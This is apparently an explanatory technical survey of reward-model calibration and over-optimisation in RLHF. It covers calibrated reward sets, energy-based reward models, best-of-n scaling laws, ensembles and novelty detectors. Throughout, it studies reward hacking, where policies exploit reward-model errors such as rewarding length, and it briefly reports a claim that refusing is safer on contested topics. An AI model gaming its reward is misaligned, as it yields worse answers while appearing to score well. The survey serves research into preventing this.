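A preference probability of 70% can also mean that 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. To preserve both views, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small, weighted set of reward functions. For each response in a pair, the total weight of the functions that score that response higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it.

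They also call this pairwise calibration, but their version has to hold for each pair separately. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares. A model that gives 70% to two pairs, whose true shares are 60% and 80%, has an error of 0.01, although it is calibrated on average.

Each reward function then trains its own policy. A system could show users several policies' answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to its weight. A single Bradley–Terry reward can also express a 70–30 split, but it trains only one policy, whose answers may not follow that split.

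Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of on the order of 1/ε reward functions can achieve an error of ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt with known annotator shares, so they build the set step by step. They train each new reward model to predict the errors left by the previous ones, then adjust all the weights.

The experiments used four datasets with several ratings per pair. On average, between 63% and 84% of raters agreed with the majority, depending on the dataset. For each dataset, the team built eight reward models from Llama 3 8B. On prompts held out of training, combining two to four models was enough to get a lower error than any single deterministic reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

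The baseline in this comparison is fairly weak. A deterministic reward assigns all the probability to one response, so its error on a 70–30 pair is at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley–Terry model that predicted 70% would have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward functions predict annotator shares better than one well-calibrated reward model. The main advantage of using several reward functions is that they can produce several policies.

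Measurements are also less precise when there are few annotators. If four people rate a pair with a true 70–30 split, the observed share has a mean squared error of about 0.05, so even a perfect set of reward functions would appear to have that much error. We also can't tell from pairwise shares what people would choose from a larger set. Halpern and colleagues add that matching the population may be the wrong goal on highly contested subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

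### Learning the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* uses indirect evidence, such as how quickly an annotator decided or how many annotators agreed, to estimate how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. The method compares response times only within groups, such as pairs judged by the same annotator, because some people are slower on every pair.

Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and adds an artificial comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. It then uses the Plackett–Luce model to fit the reward gaps to this ranking. If a group contains only one real comparison, the loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss.

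Suppose an annotator decides the first comparison in one second and the second in four. If the reward gaps in favor of the chosen responses are 2 and 0.5 respectively, the ranking loss is 0.78. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.93 because the quicker decision then has the smaller gap. The combined Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases.

To test whether a model learns preference strength, the team introduced the Pearson distance correlation, the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps. It doesn't depend on the direction of each preference or the overall scale, so the tripled rewards would get a perfect score of 1 even though they give 95% for a true probability of 73%. A high correlation shows that the learned gaps are in proportion to the true ones, and a temperature can then set their scale. The ranking loss doesn't set that scale from choice frequencies alone, so converting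 its gaps with the Bradley–Terry formula may not give calibrated probabilities.

On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. With MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations for each pair, using agreement among annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using response times worked poorly, possibly because annotators were also answering other questions about each pair. Using the preference strength that annotators reported raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The true reward gaps in MultiPref are unknown, so these results show that ranking improved but not whether the gaps became more accurate.

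### Learning a distribution over ratings

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, introduced in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. If p₁ and p₂ are the rating distributions for two responses, the probability that the first is preferred is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σₛ p₁(s) · [sum of p₂(t) over all ratings t below s].

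Suppose the first response is equally likely to deserve a 7 or an 8, and the second a 6 or a 7. The formula gives the first response a 75% chance of winning and the second no chance. The remaining 25% is the probability of a tie. Predicting a forced choice requires dividing that 25% between the responses, and an even split raises the first response's chance to 87.5%.

A distribution over scores can represent disagreement that a single score hides, for example by putting half its probability on 2 and half on 8. But training on ordinary comparisons doesn't ensure that the distribution matches the spread of human opinion. The training objective tends to push the scores of chosen responses toward 9 and those of rejected ones toward 1, so a narrow distribution may reflect the objective more than a consensus.

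The team therefore added labels for absolute quality, assigning ratings 1–3 to bad responses, 4–6 to normal ones and 7–9 to good ones. Its procedure, Region Flooding Tuning, concentrates probability in the labeled range while still pushing chosen and rejected responses apart. The team tested calibration on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of response pairs, using models based on Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
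|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These figures measure whether the model assigned each response to the right quality level, using labels checked by GPT-4o and people, not whether its preference probabilities match the choices between responses. The last model also had an advantage because its training data included labels for the same three levels. Adding those labels improved calibration on quality levels but lowered accuracy on the benchmark's standard test, choosing the better response, from 91.3% to 88.9%.

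### Learning an energy over scores

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, give an energy to every possible score s of a response, instead of one energy to the response itself:

p(s|x, y) = exp(−E(φ(x, y), s)) / Z(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is an existing reward model's internal summary of the prompt and response. Low energy means a score is plausible for the response, so a terrible response should have low energy at a low score. The partition function Z(x, y) is an integral over the score, which is a single number, so a computer can approximate it easily, unlike a sum over all possible responses.

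Training keeps the existing reward model fixed. The model first scores the responses in its own preference data, and training discards the pairs it ranks incorrectly (about 25%). A small network, about 3% of the reward model's size, then learns the energy through noise-contrastive estimation. For each remaining response, the network has to distinguish the original score, shifted slightly at random, from 768 scores drawn from a Gaussian centered on the original with a standard deviation of 3.5.

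To score a new response, the method starts from the original reward if it lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random number in that range. It then takes up to 50 gradient steps toward lower energy and returns a single number, the lowest-energy score it finds. The original rewards had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31 on the training data. If they were roughly Gaussian, about 40% fell outside the range and would get a random starting point.

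Unlike temperature scaling, this procedure can change the order of responses. In one example, the prompt asks for a speech arguing that one gender is superior. The original model scored a refusal at 7.10 and a speech that complied at 10.59. The procedure changed these scores to 6.46 and 0.49, which put the refusal first.

Lochab and Zhang mainly tested the method on a reward model with only 44 million parameters. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 55.1% to 56.2%, while an ensemble of three reward models reached at most 55.2%. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.5% on difficult chat questions, from 40.9% to 42.4% on safety and from 67.5% to 68.5% on reasoning, but fell from 81.0% to 78.2% on ordinary chat. Random guessing would average 50%, so the original model was worse than chance on difficult chat and safety. On another benchmark, accuracy on harmlessness pairs rose from 52.1% to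 58.1%.

The average gains on RewardBench were similar for somewhat larger models but shrank for a strong one:

| Size of the original reward model | Original accuracy | With the energy model |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 58.2% | 59.1% |
| 2.6 billion | 57.0% | 58.2% |
| 8 billion | 93.1% | 93.4% |

Lochab and Zhang also used RewardBench to compare training settings, including the width of the Gaussian, so these small gains may look better than they would on new data.

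Lochab and Zhang evaluate accuracy and policy training, not whether predicted preference probabilities match observed choices. They note that the preference probability has no simple formula in their model, though numerical integration could approximate it. As evidence that the model captures uncertainty, they report that its score distributions had an average variance of 3.14 on an ordinary chat task, compared with 1.18 to 1.86 on tasks from the other categories. Wider distributions make sense for open-ended chat, but these variances don't establish that the model makes more mistakes where its distributions are wider.

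The training procedure is another reason to check calibration directly. The energy model learns from the original model's scores, and human choices only determine which pairs to discard. The discarded pairs are the ones the original model got wrong, so the remaining data don't show how often that model makes mistakes.

Lochab and Zhang also used the refined scores to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with 3,000 steps of PPO. They measured its progress with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which had also supplied the preference labels for the original reward model. At each KL penalty they tested, the policy reached a higher peak gold reward when trained with the energy model than with the original reward model or the ensembles, though the lead narrowed under a strong penalty. The energy model also delayed the policy's exploitation of errors in the reward but didn't prevent it.

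## Responses and prompts unlike the training data

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, but that order must be correct for the responses it selects. As n grows, the selected responses become rarer under π₀ and less like those that annotators compared. Training a policy on the reward has the same effect. A reward model can therefore rank nearly every ordinary pair correctly and still give bad answers the highest scores. Its energies also don't reliably indicate whether a prompt or response is unlike the training data.

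### A rare mistake at the top of the ranking

Suppose one in 1,000 responses from π₀ is bad but gets the top score, and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. It misranks only pairs that contain one bad and one ordinary response, so it ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column below assumes that the true rewards of ordinary responses are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that bad responses have a true reward of −5.

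| n | Chance of returning a bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.47 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

As the number of candidates n grows, the learned reward of the selected response keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at around 50 candidates. No order-preserving transformation can fix this, because the reward model ranks some responses in the wrong order. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this error, because only about two of 1,000 random pairs would contain it, while annotators would disagree on hundreds.

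Checking the winners is more informative than checking random responses, because 100 random responses would probably include no bad ones, while 100 winners of best-of-1,000 would include about 63. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses calibration among the highest scores as a warning sign of this failure. It presents the test as an audit to run before deployment, which requires an independent way to verify the answers.

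### How true quality rises and then falls

Over-optimisation occurs when pushing the learned reward higher lowers the true quality of the responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they measured true quality with the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then tracked the gold reward as they optimised responses against each proxy.

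Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from π₀. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Suppose it peaks at n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. At n = 60,000, the policy would still have 91% of its peak gain, and the gain would reach zero only at about 50 billion candidates. This decline is much gentler than in the one-in-1,000 example, where a single severe error decides the outcome. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

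For PPO, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). The gold reward rose and fell at larger divergences under PPO than under best-of-n. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also describes methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

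Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and both have mean zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of s, the average gold reward is then

s · Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to errors outside the range of the training data. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 200 words and tended to prefer longer ones, so the reward model learned to add 0.01 per word. It would then score a 2,000-word answer 18 points above a 200-word one, although the annotators never compared answers that long.

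Collecting new comparisons during training brings such responses into the data. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round and the distances covered in each round sum to d.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. They prove that a policy with divergence K from π₀ can gain at most

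σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K holds because a policy close to π₀ can't concentrate on the best responses. The limit involving M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which on average 2pM suit the prompt. Even if the best of these could be identified from the comparisons, its average advantage would not exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Once K reaches roughly log(pM), further optimisation can add little. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise this threshold by only 6.9 nats.

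Because the rewards in this model are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models learn mostly from features that responses share, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates for each.

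For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which of the two fits better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fits were slightly worse.

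If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by 41%. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. A developer may therefore choose an n that is too small or too large and get less than this peak.

### Coverage and cautious selection

The earlier analysis that found best-of-n suboptimal for average reward comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's mean squared error ε² on responses from π₀, and ask how close a selection method can come to a better target policy π. The answer depends on coverage:

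C = average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses y drawn from π.

If 10% of π₀'s responses are correct and the target policy gives only those, in the same relative proportions, C is 10. For any selection method, there are cases where its average true reward is at least ¼√(Cε²) below the target's. A small average error on ordinary responses can therefore become a large error on the rare responses that the target policy uses.

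For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²).

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. To see where the square root comes from, suppose ε² is 0.001. The error could be 0.1 on one response in 10. If those responses get the top scores, best-of-10 returns one of them 65% of the time and can lose 0.1 when it does. With the same ε², the error could instead be 1 on one response in 1,000, which causes most of its loss when n is near 1,000.

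Even with the best choice of n, the upper bound on the shortfall is about (Cε²)^(1/3), while other methods can lower it to about √(Cε²). If Cε² is 0.001, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best n also depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which samples from

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − τ)/λ},

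where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy when a χ² penalty, based on the squared difference between π/π₀ and 1, replaces the KL penalty. To sample from it, the method estimates τ from n draws, then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor.

Under the pessimistic policy, a response's probability grows linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. Suppose ordinary responses score 0.5 and one in 1,000 is bad but scores 1. At λ = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy returns a bad response 96% of the time and the pessimistic policy 1.1% of the time. The same λ doesn't impose the same overall caution under the two penalties, but the linear rule also limits how much more likely any response can become. With this λ and rewards between 0 and 1, it can multiply a response's probability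 under π₀ by at most 21, whereas the exponential rule can multiply it by up to 485 million.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the result, because τ shifts by the same amount. But the gaps between rewards matter, since doubling them has the same effect as halving λ. The protection against over-optimisation therefore means giving up best-of-n's main advantage, which is that it needs only the order of the rewards.

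In the experiments, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage change in its accuracy with up to 8,192 candidates per problem:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

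Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model. Across all tasks, many differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favors pessimism because the team tuned λ but not n. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. When this happens, their theory predicts that best-of-n is already nearly optimal.

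Another approach penalises unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts curiosity, which reinforcement learning uses to encourage exploration, into a form of pessimism for best-of-n. The method works with a single existing reward model without retraining it.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to π₀, but this limits the damage from reward errors only if extreme errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from π₀ near zero, but no more utility than π₀.

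For example, suppose that for any large t, a share 1/t² of π₀'s responses score above t. One response in 10¹² then scores above a million. A policy that raises the share scoring above a million to one in 100,000, and otherwise copies π₀, gains at least 10 points of average reward at a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its responses are unchanged, so users see no benefit. If the rewards were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, no policy could gain more than 0.017 at that divergence.

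Training may not find such a policy, because other policies can also score well on the objective. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

A bounded reward, such as the quantile reward, rules out this failure in KL-penalised training, but it doesn't help methods that use only the order of the rewards. Kwa and colleagues also consider one such method, which keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have sufficiently heavier tails than utility, the average utility of those responses falls back to π₀'s average as the threshold rises. Applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the rewards and the threshold doesn't change which responses are kept.

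The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly Gaussian, but its scores for random token strings were harder to interpret. The team also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a divergence of 13 nats.

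However, light tails are not enough for safety. In the one-in-1,000 example, best-of-n fails even if all the errors are moderate in size, because they occur only on bad responses and so are not independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice.

### What an ensemble can correct

Combining reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models overrates one response in 1,000, independently of the others, and the developer uses the median score. The median is too high only when at least two models overrate the same response, which happens about three times in a million. Best-of-1,000 then returns an overrated response about 0.3% of the time. If all three models overrate the same responses, it returns one 63% of the time, the same as with a single model.

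Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the two tasks with human preference data. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements.

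Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors. When one of them selected a response, the others from that run scored it higher than models from other runs did. A developer who checks for over-optimisation with a closely related reward model may therefore underestimate it.

Ensembles also run into the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows:

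| Reward model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | −9 | −10 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Two of the three models score A higher than B, but the median always comes from the second model, so it is higher for B. The mean is higher for A, because the constants add the same amount to both responses. Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem by adding a small penalty, η[r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)]², to the loss for each pair. This pushes the two rewards toward a sum of zero, so all the models use the same convention. If the scores in the table were centered this way, the median would also be higher for A.

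The team combined the scores of five reward models at a time, using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but they didn't eliminate over-optimisation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The members of each ensemble all tended to reward these habits.

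*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the policy approaches the one that is best under the models' average reward, which still contains the bias they share. An ensemble also does not always beat a single model. On a benchmark that Lochab and Zhang used, three ensembles averaged between 41.1% and 41.9%, while their single base model reached 42.7%.

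### Energy as a measure of novelty in classifiers

If errors are most likely on unfamiliar responses, a system could look for unfamiliar inputs and treat their scores with caution. Energies already serve this purpose for image classifiers. A classifier gives image x a logit fᵢ(x) for each class i, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of the image as

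E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x).

The formula treats −fᵢ(x) as the joint energy of image x and class i. Summing exp(fᵢ(x)) over the classes gives exp(−E(x)). If all images shared one partition function, this sum would be proportional to the image's probability, so higher energy would mean a less likely image.

The usual alternative is the classifier's confidence, its highest class probability. Confidence doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to all of them lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the confidence unchanged. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, had 100% confidence on a familiar image and 99% on an image of a house number. Their energies were −11.2 and −7.1, which are much easier to tell apart.

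The team tested this classifier on six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On average, the confidence threshold wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images, and the energy threshold 33%. But averaged over all possible thresholds, confidence did slightly better on two of the six sets.

The standard classification loss doesn't set the average of the logits either, because it depends only on differences between them. But training can still lower the energy of familiar images by raising the correct class's logit above the others. If ten logits average zero, the energy is −2.3 when they are all equal, and about −9 when the correct class has a logit of 9 and the others −1. Because the loss doesn't fix the average, the energy score has to be tested on each classifier to see how well it works.

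Liu, Owens and colleagues also set the energy level deliberately. They fine-tuned the classifier with a large collection of other images, penalising high energy on familiar images and low energy on the others. This reduced the share of wrongly accepted unfamiliar images to 3.3%.

### Why a reward model does not inherit this signal

A reward is also a negative energy, but its level is weak evidence of whether a prompt resembles the training data. Dai and Du note that the same energy function can define either a joint distribution over x and y or a conditional distribution of y given x. The two differ only in their partition functions. The joint model divides by one constant Z for all prompts and responses, so the probability of a prompt is Z(x)/Z, where Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E(x, y)) over its responses. The conditional model divides by each prompt's own Z(x), which removes the information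 about how probable the prompt is.

Preference training fits only the conditional distribution of responses given a prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt rescales Z(x) but changes no comparison between its responses. Same-prompt comparisons therefore don't determine Z(x), the quantity that would measure how familiar the prompt is.

The constant cancels between responses to a single prompt, but Bradley–Terry training can still leave low energies on responses that never occur in the data. Maximum-likelihood training would tend to correct these energies, because it raises the energy of the model's own samples. Bradley–Terry training directly raises the energy only of rejected responses in the dataset. For responses outside the dataset, the energy depends on how the network generalises, which is why DPO could give answers to the wrong prompt implicit rewards close to those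 of ordinary rejected answers.

The 2,000-word answer is unlike anything in the training data, but it has a very high reward and so a very low energy. A detector that flags high energy would miss it, and best-of-n favors it. Even a perfectly accurate reward would measure quality rather than similarity to the training data, so a common but rude reply would have high energy and an excellent but unusual one would have low energy.

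### Accuracy, calibration and detection on translated text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) adapted the energy score to reward models in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa and the English Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. To create unfamiliar inputs, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

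For a pair of responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, their novelty score is

S = −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂).

The last column of the table gives the chance that a random translated example gets a higher novelty score than a random English one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
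| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translating the responses did much more harm than translating the prompts, and it made the reward model more overconfident. Translating only the prompts slightly improved calibration. Another test replaced, inserted or deleted random words. Accuracy fell less than expected, even when the prompts became completely random. The reward model's score for a summary may depend largely on the summary's wording and very little on the text it summarises.

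Moderate changes to the words in the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so calibration worsened. After extreme changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original text. This improvement is of limited use, because predictions near 50% can be calibrated without helping anyone choose between responses. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the original preference labels may no longer apply to such text.

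The detector did better than chance, but not well enough to rely on. With a threshold that accepts 95% of English examples, it would miss 60% to 72% of the translated ones, depending on which parts were translated.

The detector's score S depends mostly on how high the rewards are. When one reward is much higher than the other, S is close to the negative of the higher reward, so the detector flags pairs in which both responses score low. If two responses score 0 and 1, S is −1.31. Adding 5 to both rewards lowers S to −6.31 without changing the preference between the responses. This reward model happened to give translated text lower scores, but the training loss doesn't require that, and another model that fits the same comparisons could score it higher. The detector also can't distinguish two unfamiliar summaries from two familiar but poor ones.

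A detector based only on the model's confidence uses the gap between the rewards, so it doesn't depend on their arbitrary level. It performed worse than S when the team changed random words, which suggests that the level carried some information about novelty for this model. The experiment covered one fairly small reward model and one dataset, so a developer would have to check whether the same is true of any other reward model.

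### Detectors based on features and disagreement

A developer with access to the reward model's internal summary φ(x, y) can measure novelty without using the reward at all. The Mahalanobis distance compares the summary with those of familiar examples:

distance² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ),

where μ is the mean of the familiar summaries and Σ is their covariance matrix. A difference of a given size counts for more in a direction in which familiar examples hardly vary. If the summary records length, this distance could flag the 2,000-word answer despite its high reward. Adding a constant to the reward has no effect on it.

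*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses this distance to look for over-optimisation. The familiar examples are responses from a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the paper measures how far responses move from them after reinforcement learning. The tests covered three language models and 15 datasets, and GPT-4 identified the responses that exploited the reward model.

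The Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the features. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors in reinforcement learning, notes that the distance is sensitive to the estimated covariance and assumes that familiar data form a roughly elliptical cloud. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that its performance on images varied greatly across classifiers, partly because the feature vectors varied in length. Scaling every vector to the same length improved detection consistently across 44 models. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes another option, the distance to the k-th nearest familiar example, which doesn't require an elliptical cloud.

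Methods based on feature distance need the model's internal features and a set of examples similar to its training data. LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score partly because developers often have neither for reward models that other organisations trained. Feature distance can also miss an error if the network represents a bad response much like a good one.

Disagreement within an ensemble can be measured from scores alone, but this requires several reward models. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the developer should compare the gaps between responses or centre the scores first. In the earlier table, the three models' scores for A range from −9 to 11, mostly because of these constants, although the first and third models give exactly the same gap between A and B. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that disagreement isn't a calibrated probability of error. Disagreement also doesn't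 reveal mistakes that all the models share, such as the preference for formulaic answers in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

Even a perfect novelty detector wouldn't identify which scores are wrong. In the translation experiment, it would flag every translated prompt, but when the responses were in English, the reward model was only two percentage points less accurate on those prompts than usual. Having people review them all would be expensive and correct few additional mistakes.
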